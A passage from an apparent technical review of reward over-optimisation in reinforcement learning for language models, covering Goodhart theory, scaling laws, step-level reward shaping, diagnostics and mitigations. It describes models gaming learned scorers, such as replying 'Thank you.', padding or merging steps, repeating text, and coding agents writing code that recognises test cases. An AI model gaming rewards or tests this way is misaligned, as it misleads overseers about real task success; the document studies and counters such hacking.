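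An average error is measured on the attempts that supplied the data, but optimisation changes which attempts the agent makes. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function can be accurate on its training data and still fail to produce good behaviour once an agent maximises it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Such a proxy can be imperfect but still safe to optimise. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three equally, but the proxy rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the proxy is safe, because no set earns a higher proxy reward than another while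 giving the owner less.

The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can choose at random. If the robot always cleans just the attic, its reward is 1 and the owner's is 1. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time, its reward is 0.5 and the owner's is 1.5. The robot therefore gets more reward from the policy that is worse for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent may use any random policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

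Language models choose their words at random, so the result is relevant to them. But a proxy can be hackable without going wrong in practice, because the definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, including pairs that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict.

Karwowski and colleagues explain why the decline often comes late. For example, suppose an agent can gather evidence, in an amount $x$, and write suggestive hints, in an amount $y$, each between 0 and 1. The true reward is $x-0.3y$, but the learned reward is $x+0.5y$. Starting from zero, the agent moves in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest, which adds two units of evidence for every unit of hints. The true reward rises to 0.85, at $x=1$ and $y=0.5$. The agent then has no more evidence to gather, so it can raise the learned reward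 only by writing more hints. As $y$ rises to 1, the true reward falls to 0.70 while the learned reward climbs from 1.25 to 1.50.

A similar argument applies in general. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation moves the frequencies through the interior until they reach a face, then along that face, possibly in a direction that lowers the true reward. The risk grows with the angle between the estimated and true rewards and with the number of faces already reached.

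Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. They randomly generated true rewards and used proxies at various angles to them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

They also derive a rule for when optimising the proxy is safe. If the true reward may lie at any angle up to θ from the proxy, a change of policy is safe only if the proxy gain, divided by the size of the change in behaviour, is at least $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, θ is 43 degrees and the threshold is 0.77. The proxy gains 1.12 per unit of change on the first stretch and 0.50 on the second, so a designer who followed the rule would stop at the corner, where the true reward peaks. In the simulations the rule prevented every decline, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average,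 because it allows for every true reward within the angle. It also needs a reliable estimate of θ.

### The rise and fall measured

Tracking true quality through heavy optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model served as the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses according to which one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while recording the gold score.

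They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. This moves the policy from its starting point by a KL divergence of

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

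$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. To see how the first curve behaves, take α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
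| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Beyond that, the policy is worse than the one it started from. The last row of the table extrapolates beyond the evidence, because the researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 responses and confirmed its predictions only up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

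The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently after its peak. The gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, regardless of the curve's constants. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method is a poor guide to the right limit for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores.

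Larger proxies produced a smaller β, so the gold score declined later and more gently. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started at a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes of a 2022 model, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

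If errors were normal and independent of quality, the gold score would keep rising roughly in proportion to $d$, at a fixed fraction of the proxy score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the initial gap between the slopes of the gold and proxy scores to regressional Goodhart, and the gold score's later decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in the models they tested, think the gold score falls because the responses a proxy overrates most also tend to be bad.

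### How the amount of data changes the curve

The 2022 experiment found no simple law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a designer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$, they prove that the average true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

In the proof, true quality is assumed to be normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and $p$ is the probability that a given response is a possible answer to the question.

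Each part of the formula comes from a simple bound. Moving a policy by $K$ nats can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the designer knows nothing about the rest. The best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, which limits how good the known responses can be. Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of the formula's limit.

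The limit on improvement therefore rises very slowly as data is added. With $p$ at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, a 37% increase for 500 times the data. The formula also implies that the KL allowance, which sets how far to optimise, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. An allowance copied from another project could be too small or too large if the datasets differ in size.

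To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and for each one found the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to 99.2% to choose between the two. The evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies when the labels were free of noise.

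The experiment supports slow, logarithmic growth better than it supports the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policy. They selected or reweighted existing responses, so they didn't test what happens when a policy learns behaviour that its starting version almost never showed.

The theory doesn't predict a decline, either. Its ideal proxy scores each response at its expected true quality given all the comparisons. The expected gain in score then equals the expected true gain under every policy the theory allows, so further optimisation may stop helping but can't hurt. Scarce data alone would produce a plateau. A decline must come from ways a trained network departs from the ideal, such as giving unfamiliar responses high scores when it should give them average ones.

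An outcome model faces one further limit. The theory lets true quality rise indefinitely, whereas a chance of success stops at 1.

### What the agent is really maximising

All these results concern agents whose objective is a learned score. Whether an agent trained on step gains has such an objective depends on how the gains enter its reward.

If the shaping is exact, the terminal potential is zero and the final reward is the true outcome, a policy that earns more total reward can't have a worse real outcome. Later steps subtract whatever the invented source adds to one step's reward, so the total ranks every policy as the true outcome does. An identical ranking is the only relationship that always passes Skalse and colleagues' test. The model's errors don't change which policy is best, and a more thorough search brings the agent closer to what the checker rewards.

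If the outcome model's score for the finished attempt replaces the true result, training optimises that score. In the invented-source example, the agent can earn a reward of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 by using the trick every time, while its real success rate falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

Many methods lie between these cases because they add a learned reward to the true result. Suppose the learned reward is multiplied by a weight $w$ and its errors don't cancel. Switching to the trick raises the learned reward by 0.75 and lowers the true one by 0.15, so it increases the total if $w$ is above 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. For a policy that already succeeds 60% of the time, and whose chances the model predicts correctly, the trick raises the learned reward by only 0.35 and lowers real success by 0.55. The total then increases only if $w$ is above 1.57, a much higher threshold than for the weaker policy.

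The learned part of the reward may also have more influence than the designer's chosen weight implies. When every attempt in a group fails, the true results are equal and cancel, so the learned part alone determines the update. This happens on hard questions, where step rewards are supposed to help most, and nothing then limits the effect of the outcome model's errors.

One-turn credit, as in *CIGPO* and ΔBelief-RL, has a similar effect, because the invented source still earns a credit of 0.75. The outcome rewards in both methods discourage such tricks, but the guarantee that comes with exact shaping doesn't apply to either.

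### When the recorded outcome is the wrong target

So far, the true objective has been the checker's score, but that score can also fail to reflect what people want. In the bridge example, the agent found one opening date for rail traffic and another for road traffic. It picked one, and the checker marked it correct. The person asking might well have wanted to know that there were two possible answers, but the checker gives no extra credit for saying so. It gives a correct answer 1 whether the agent chose it carefully or by luck.

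Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that their experiment leaves out this problem because the gold model defines the objective. Human labels would add a second source of over-optimisation, because people sometimes choose what only appears to match their intention. Gao et al. cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The 2026 experiment also leaves out this problem.

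A better outcome model doesn't help when the recorded result differs from the real outcome. Suppose a coding agent can solve a problem properly, which passes the tests 60% of the time, or write code that recognises the test cases, which passes 95% of the time but is useful only 10% of the time. A perfectly calibrated outcome model will predict 0.60 and 0.95. Exact shaping will preserve the second approach's advantage, and the model will pass every calibration test, because those tests compare its predictions with whether the code passed, not whether it was useful.

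In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that this gap becomes more dangerous as agents become more capable. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. A reward for passing tests is such an objective. An agent that acts at random achieves little, good or bad; a robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, falls over. A supremely capable agent that maximises an objective unrelated to human wishes might rearrange the world to suit that objective. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two cases.

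They prove that, under their conditions, an extremely capable agent will cause a catastrophe with almost any fixed objective of this kind, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people value. This information is measured in bits, and a dataset of human choices can't convey more bits than it takes to store. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable results. The 2022 experiment showed the same rise and fall on a much smaller scale.

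The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that the objective never changes, that the agent finds the exact optimum with full knowledge of its environment, and that pursuing an unrelated objective destroys nearly all value. Marklund and colleagues support the last assumption with informal examples rather than a derivation. A search agent limited to a few turns is far from meeting these conditions. One of their examples, a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, could find far more outcomes that its designers never thought to score. If its reward depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests, a more accurate outcome model would only help it find those outcomes sooner.

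## Recognising over-optimisation in a training run

A rising learned reward doesn't show whether the policy is improving or exploiting the scorer's errors, so a designer also has to record something else, such as whether the answers are right. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a method called PURE to train three language models on mathematics, in a series of runs that failed in several different ways. They logged whether the answers were right even in runs where this had no effect on the reward.

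### PURE: a good scorer and a misleading sum

PURE's scorer is a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. It did well on the usual tests. Its F1 score on ProcessBench was 57.5, slightly above the 56.5 of the best scorer in the benchmark's original comparison. When used to choose among 1,024 answers to each question in a standard mathematics test, it picked a correct answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote.

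The usual rule credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. PURE instead credits it with the lowest score from that step onwards, and gives nothing to steps that come after the lowest-scoring one, on the view that a solution is only as good as its worst step. In practice, PURE replaces each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

and then adds up the results in the usual way. With $T$ at 0.1, as in the main runs, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest scores.

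The table applies the exact versions of both rules to an attempt from the paper. The first three steps plan a solution and the other six carry it out.

| Step | Score | Summed credit | Minimum-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solving | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving, wrong | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
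| 6, solving | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving, wrong | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving, wrong | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving, wrong | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The scorer correctly gave every wrong step a negative score and every other step a positive one, but summing the scores still encourages the planning steps and discourages all the solving steps, including the two correct ones. The attempt totals 2.54, but would have totalled 2.71 if the model had stopped after the plan. Minimum-based credit discourages the whole attempt up to its worst step, much as a wrong final answer would.

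### What happened in the runs

The models trained on about 8,000 problems, making eight attempts at each. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both runs with summed credit collapsed at update 25. By update 80, their average score on five benchmarks was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. One of these runs collapsed even though it also used true answers for a tenth of the problems.

Minimum-based credit kept training stable for more than 200 updates. The table shows average benchmark scores for the best checkpoint of each run.

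| Model | Before training | Scorer only | True answers only | Scorer, plus true answers for a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The paper reports an average of 49.3 for the scorer-only run of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five scores behind it average 48.3, the same as for true answers alone. It also lists identical results for two Qwen2.5-7B runs, one scorer-only and one that used true answers, so one of the two may be mislabelled. Even so, the scorer did about as well as 8,000 true answers, and runs that used it reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the updates.

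Reporting the best checkpoint hides what happened afterwards. At update 270 of the scorer-only run, the share of right answers fell sharply while the learned reward rose. The same kind of failure occurred in every scorer-only experiment. A designer with no correct answers to check against who kept the checkpoint with the highest learned reward would probably have kept a broken model.

Adding true answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this in the main run and gave the best average for all three models. The run's stability is better evidence for using a few true answers than the 5-point improvement for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because most of that improvement comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Accuracy on AMC23 was 82.5% with the added answers and 60.0% without them. On the other four benchmarks, the average was 46.0 with them and 45.4 without.

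### Planning, one long step and "Thank you."

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues describe three ways in which the models earned reward without solving problems. In the first, a model planned but never calculated. Asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, it wrote seven steps about which identities might help, the last of which was to add up results it didn't have. Such steps contained nothing for the scorer to mark as wrong, and because credit was summed over the steps, each one increased the reward.

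In the second, the model wrote its whole solution as one very long step. It did this because the baseline subtracted the average score per step from every step, which penalises extra steps when the average is positive, as happens with step gains. The training code split solutions into steps at blank lines, and the model learned to stop writing blank lines, so the scorer could give only one score to the entire solution instead of one to each step. One such solution gave the length of a triangle's median as √545, or about 23.3, when the correct answer is 30. The researchers fixed this with a baseline that averages over tokens and divides by a fixed maximum length.

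The third was the most common in scorer-only runs, all of which eventually ended this way. The model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing, and got a high score. The researchers blame the scorer's design. It reads from left to right and scores each step using only the question and the text so far, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows.

Minimum-based credit probably contributed too. Under that rule, another step can lower a solution's score but never raise it, so a model is rewarded for leaving out risky steps. Summed credit instead encourages padding with harmless ones. If each step of a genuine solution had a 5% chance of a bad mark, a nine-step solution would have a 37% chance of at least one, whereas "Thank you." contains no mathematics that could be wrong.

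### A collapse within five updates

Another run failed even though it used true answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the mixed reward but doubled the scorer's weight. For 360 updates, training went well, and the only highly repetitive attempts were wrong. At update 361, some very long, repetitive attempts reached the right answer, and the automatic checker passed them. By update 365, rewards and accuracy had fallen sharply.

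The researchers conclude that these attempts caused the collapse by teaching the model to repeat itself. They tried giving such attempts a reward of 0, but this didn't help much. The model switched to repeating the same content in different words, which their repetition measure couldn't detect. That fits their explanation, but the repetition could also have been only a symptom of a policy that was already breaking down. The run saved a checkpoint only every 50 updates, so nobody looking at checkpoints alone would have seen the collapse begin.

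### What carries over to step gains

PURE's scorer rates whether steps are correct, not how much they change the chance of success. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also draws this distinction.

With exact step gains, planning without solving isn't rewarded. If the agent in the bridge example writes a plan and stops, or replies "Thank you.", the checker gives 0 and the gains add up to −0.20, whatever the outcome model predicted earlier. Combining several steps into one doesn't change the total. The advice to stop summing therefore applies to scores that don't telescope.

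Minimum-based credit would be a poor choice for step gains. The lowest gain in the successful bridge attempt is the −0.05 for the misspelling, so the first two steps would each get −0.05. The last two steps, which found the right page and gave the right answer, would get nothing.

If a checker passes repetitive answers, step gains also reward them, because the gains add up to the checker's verdict. An agent may still get reward for an empty reply if a learned prediction replaces the true result at the end.

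### Failures in 2026

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with a learned prediction as the reward instead of the true result. One of their scorers predicts the chance of success after each step, and they used its last prediction as the reward. The last prediction equals the starting prediction plus the sum of the step gains, so the experiment is very close to training on step gains without a true outcome. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3–4%.

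To see what the scorer was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to problems from the following year without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the increase. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems hardly changed.

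A second scorer checked each solution for the first wrong step, and the reward was the solution's lowest score. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model's entire answer to every problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This closely resembles the third failure in PURE, with a different scorer. The problems were too hard for such a small model from the start, so these runs show reward rising without learning but are weak evidence of how much ability a better model might lose.

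Search agents trained on information gain have shown a milder problem. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared agents trained with IGPO and with outcome rewards alone under the same conditions. With Qwen3-8B, both answered about 49% of test questions correctly, but the IGPO agent made 2.99 searches per question and the outcome-only agent made 1.72. On a further 2,000 questions, 40% of the documents the IGPO agent retrieved repeated earlier ones, compared with 4% for the outcome-only agent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when the answer is wrong, the gain rewards dominate the update and push the agent to search too much.

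The IGPO agent answered slightly more of the 2,000 questions correctly (66.1% against 64.0%), even though its search figures look like reward hacking. When the researchers gave an untrained model the same search histories and asked it for the next query, 36% of its results were repeats too. Most of the repetition therefore came from searching for longer, and little from worse queries. On this evidence, the gain reward led the agent to waste searches but did not make its answers worse.

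IGPO did much more damage to Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model without instruction training. The IGPO agent searched exactly once per question and answered 29.7% correctly, compared with 45.5% for an agent trained on outcome rewards alone. Zhao and colleagues think the base model's probabilities were too unreliable to use as a reward, but they didn't test this separately.

In *InfoPO*, the variable weight on the information reward mattered a great deal. With a fixed weight, generic open questions made up 31.2% of the top tenth of turns by information reward, up from 12.4%. Conversations grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5, and responses became a third longer. The 7-billion-parameter model's average performance fell from 0.455 to 0.400. *InfoPO* is the clearest of these cases of a gain-based reward making behaviour worse, because the two versions differed only in the weighting.

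### True results beside the learned reward

The most useful measurement is the true success rate on tasks kept out of training, plotted on the same chart as the learned reward. Success on the training tasks is not enough, because the model can exploit loopholes in them. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), training accuracy climbed steeply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. The paper lists two common sources of loopholes: training data that accidentally reveals the answer, and questions with so few possible answers that guessing often works.

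The clearest warning is a learned reward that rises while true success falls. A weaker warning is a large rise in reward with very little improvement in success. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this by dividing the gain in accuracy by the gain in reward. The ratio was 0.17 for a reward that checked only the format of answers, and between 0.72 and 0.77 for rewards that took the answer into account.

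The total of correctly summed step gains already includes the true result, so comparing the two won't reveal any drift. The designer should instead compare the last prediction before the answer, 0.60 in the bridge example, with how often such attempts succeed.

Small test sets can't show a modest decline. If about half the answers are right and the two checkpoints' results are treated as independent, each checkpoint needs roughly 800 tasks for a fall of 5 percentage points to equal two standard errors. Detecting a collapse as fast as PURE's also requires a check at every update. PURE's batches contained 512 attempts, so with true answers for a tenth of the problems, about 51 attempts per update have a known result. The standard error is then at least 7 points, so the check can detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

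True success can also fall when there is no learned reward to exploit. In most of Zhao and colleagues' longer runs, including runs that used only outcome rewards, performance peaked in the first half of training and then declined. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), the accuracy of an agent trained only on outcomes fell from 30.9% at step 200 to 19.2% at step 500. A second run that differs only in leaving out the learned reward shows how much of a decline comes from ordinary instability.

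### The gap and the distance travelled

Plotting the gap between predicted and true success against KL divergence makes it easier to compare runs that learn at different speeds. Some gap is normal even while the agent improves, as in the example of the four searches. The warning sign is that the gap starts to widen faster with each nat and true success levels off. In the curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, true success levelled off before it declined.

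KL divergence adds up over tokens, so it can rise just because answers get longer. If the policy differs from its starting version by an average of 0.005 nats per token, the total is 2.4 nats for an answer of 485 tokens and 8.4 nats for one of 1,677 tokens. Also plotting the divergence per token shows whether length explains the rise. A policy may also diverge quickly at first while it learns the required format, which is harmless. But if the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a small divergence doesn't prove that a run is safe.

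### Calibration on current attempts

Calibration tests done before training go out of date as the policy changes, because the scorer increasingly has to extrapolate (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

The designer should therefore repeat the tests on fresh attempts throughout the run, grouping the results by step number and checking the highest predictions separately. If the outcome model predicts a 90% chance of success for a group of unfinished attempts and only 60% of them succeed, the policy may have found something that the model overrates. This is more concerning if the gap grows from one test to the next and is largest among the highest predictions, because training favours those.

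Predictions that are too low are usually not a sign of over-optimisation. For example, the outcome model may have learned that the policy recovers from a misspelt search 30% of the time, when training has since raised this to 45%. Predictions that are too high can also have other causes, such as harder questions or a new turn limit that cuts attempts short. Testing on the same questions under the same limits each time rules out both of these causes.

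### Steps, length and repetition

A designer can record step and token counts at every update because counting them doesn't require the correct answers. A count that moves towards the turn limit, one or zero is a warning if success isn't improving. The step counts of PURE's models fell to one and then to zero, while the IGPO agents' counts rose or fell depending on the model.

Taking more steps can also be a sign of learning. In two of its three sets of tasks, *InfoPO*'s agent first asked more questions as it learned to find out what the user wanted, and later needed fewer. In the third, its conversations got shorter from the start, because the untrained model had been taking many pointless actions. Steps can also disappear for reasons other than a learned scorer. Between training steps 300 and 400, the outcome-only agent in *MultiAgent-OPD* went from searching on nearly every question to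 never searching. Over the same period, the share of attempts that gave a final answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%, which on its own would have looked like progress.

Total gain also depends on how many turns an attempt has. In *CIGPO*, attempts that broke the required format had a higher total gain than properly formatted wrong answers, but they also had more turns, averaging 2.0 compared with 1.3. The gain per turn was about 1.5 for the attempts that broke the format and 1.6 for the wrong answers.

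A designer can test whether a reward favours length itself by comparing turns of similar length. *InfoPO* paired targeted questions with generic ones of similar length. With the variable weight, the targeted questions received 0.319 more reward than the generic ones. With the fixed weight, they received 0.055 less, and the correlation between length and information reward rose from 0.157 to 0.352.

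Repetition is easy to measure because it lowers the share of two-token sequences in an answer that are unique. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a bonus for text to which a fixed language model assigned high probability cut this share from 0.713 to 0.177. Answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their average quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. This decline occurred even though the policy received the bonus only for answers that passed an automatic check.

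Longer answers naturally contain a smaller share of unique sequences, code and tables repeat for good reasons, and a search agent may repeat a query because a page failed to load. Comparing answers of similar length to similar tasks accounts for most of this harmless repetition. In PURE's collapse, the change appeared first among attempts that the checker passed, which suggests measuring repetition separately in that group. Someone also has to read a sample of those attempts, because an automatic measure can miss a point repeated in different words.

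### Gains without new evidence

A search should raise the probability of the right answer because of what it found, so a large gain on a turn that retrieved no new documents, or only irrelevant ones, is a warning sign. The agent's own words may have produced the gain, as in the "either 12 or 14 years" example.

*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026), like *InfoPO*, scores the agent's next action with and without the new text, but it hides the text with a mask instead of replacing it, so the text's length and position stay the same. A designer could apply the same mask when measuring the probability of the right answer, to check whether new evidence produced a gain. If most of the gain remains with the evidence masked, most of it came from something else.

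That doesn't prove exploitation. In the bridge example, the agent may already have both dates and raise the probability of the right answer by subtracting one from the other, which is useful work. Or it may know the answer from its original training. Zhao and colleagues found that the document collection lacked supporting evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, yet the outcome-only agent answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once.

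We can separate these cases by checking whether attempts with such gains succeed more often than other attempts at the same question. The question must be the same because, as *CIGPO* notes, a high total gain may only mean that the question was easy. Useful reasoning should raise the success rate, so if attempts with large evidence-free gains do no better than the others, the policy is probably learning to write hints.

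## Limiting over-optimisation

When a run over-optimises, the first thing to change is the form of the reward, because a new formula needs no new data and almost no extra computation. The next step is to limit how far the policy can move, although this also holds back useful learning. Changing the outcome model should come last, because it takes the most resources and can leave the most damaging errors in place.

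### Bounding the total of the step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using both the checker's verdict and a process reward model's score for each step as rewards. The algorithm added up the step scores, most of which were positive, so extra steps tended to raise the total. The model learned to add steps that contributed nothing to the solution, some of them a single word or an emoji, and one padded solution received a total of 146. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 11.2%, compared with 24.9% before training and 30.6% for a model trained on the checker's verdict alone.

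Rescaling the scores only delayed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. When the researchers padded solutions by hand, subtracting a fixed penalty per step or dividing by the number of steps could still reward the padding.

They proposed two rules instead. The *clip* rule subtracts a threshold η from each score $r_k$ and removes anything positive:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

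Most steps then receive no reward and poor steps receive a negative one. The total can't rise above zero, so padding can't increase it. Leaving out risky steps still can, as happened in PURE, so the checker's reward has to outweigh the scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues gave the checker's reward five times the weight of the scores.

The *delta* rule subtracts the next step's score from the current one. In a solution with $K$ steps,

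$$r_k^{\Delta}=\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ r_{K-1} & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

These rewards add up to the first step's score, $r_1$, however many steps follow. The later score is subtracted from the earlier one, the reverse of a step gain, and this order matters when training assigns credit. In the table, the bridge example's predictions serve as scores and have the same weight as the outcome, and each step is credited with all later rewards.

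| Step | Score | Delta reward plus outcome | Credit under delta | Credit under step gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.60 | +0.60 | 1.60 | 0.70 |
| 4 | not used | +1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Under delta, the credit for each of the first three steps is its own score plus the outcome. The same score is deducted from the reward for the previous step, which has already happened. Training therefore still pushes every step towards a high score, although only the first score affects the total. Adding more filler no longer increases the total reward, but a filler step that scores 0.95 still gets more credit than a necessary calculation that scores 0.70. Step gains avoid this because the credit subtracts the prediction made before the step, which the step can't affect.

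The rules prevented a severe failure but improved accuracy little beyond what training with the checker had achieved. With both rules together, accuracy reached 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the checker alone, a difference of about one standard error on a test of 5,000 problems. Across six models, the combination changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the model always chose its most likely next word, and by between +0.4 and +1.8 points when it sampled.

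Later results for search agents also give little reason to expect denser rewards alone to help much. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, compared an agent trained only on final answers with one trained using TIPS, which adds rewards for each turn. The outcome-only agent answered more questions correctly with both models, 39.6% compared with 38.2% for one and 45.6% compared with 40.9% for the other.

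Their own method, DAC, rewards each search with the change in a score that it can check. After each search, a second role tries to answer from the documents found so far. The score is 1 if the documents pass an automatic test of sufficiency and the second role doesn't decline to answer, and 0 otherwise. DAC answered 42.3% and 47.2% correctly, although splitting the agent into two roles contributed to this. Because the score is coarse, it would probably stay at 0 until the third step in the bridge example, so finding the first date would earn no reward.

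### Letting the true outcome decide when scores count

Methods that give each step its own score as credit lose the guarantee of exact shaping, and for them a gate is the next thing to try. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, sample eight attempts at each problem. If some are right and some wrong, the update is ordinary GRPO and ignores the learned scores. If all eight fail, each step gets the sum of its own score and the later ones in its attempt, rescaled across the group:

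$$A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma_c},\qquad c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in attempt $i$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the group.

The ablations are the best evidence for the gate. The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks. Training on outcomes alone gave 24.8%.

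| Learned reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores, as one reward for the attempt | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step (VeriGate) | 21.7% | 27.8% |

With the gate, both learned rewards did better than outcomes alone, and without it both did worse. Agrawal and colleagues report relative improvements averaging about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but the gains are only 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Most of the 12% comes from solving three of 30 AIME problems instead of two.

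A gate offers little protection on hard problems because it is open most of the time. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 17% of groups, but at a 1% success rate they all fail in 92% of groups. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, every attempt still failed on about 40% of the problems in MATH and 78% of those in a harder set, so the scorer would determine most of the updates on the harder set.

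Padding can also still increase an attempt's reward when the gate is open. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every $c_{i,j}$ in a group changes nothing, but padding adds more to some attempts than others. If every step scores 0.9, a 20-step failure starts with a sum of 18 and a five-step failure with 4.5.

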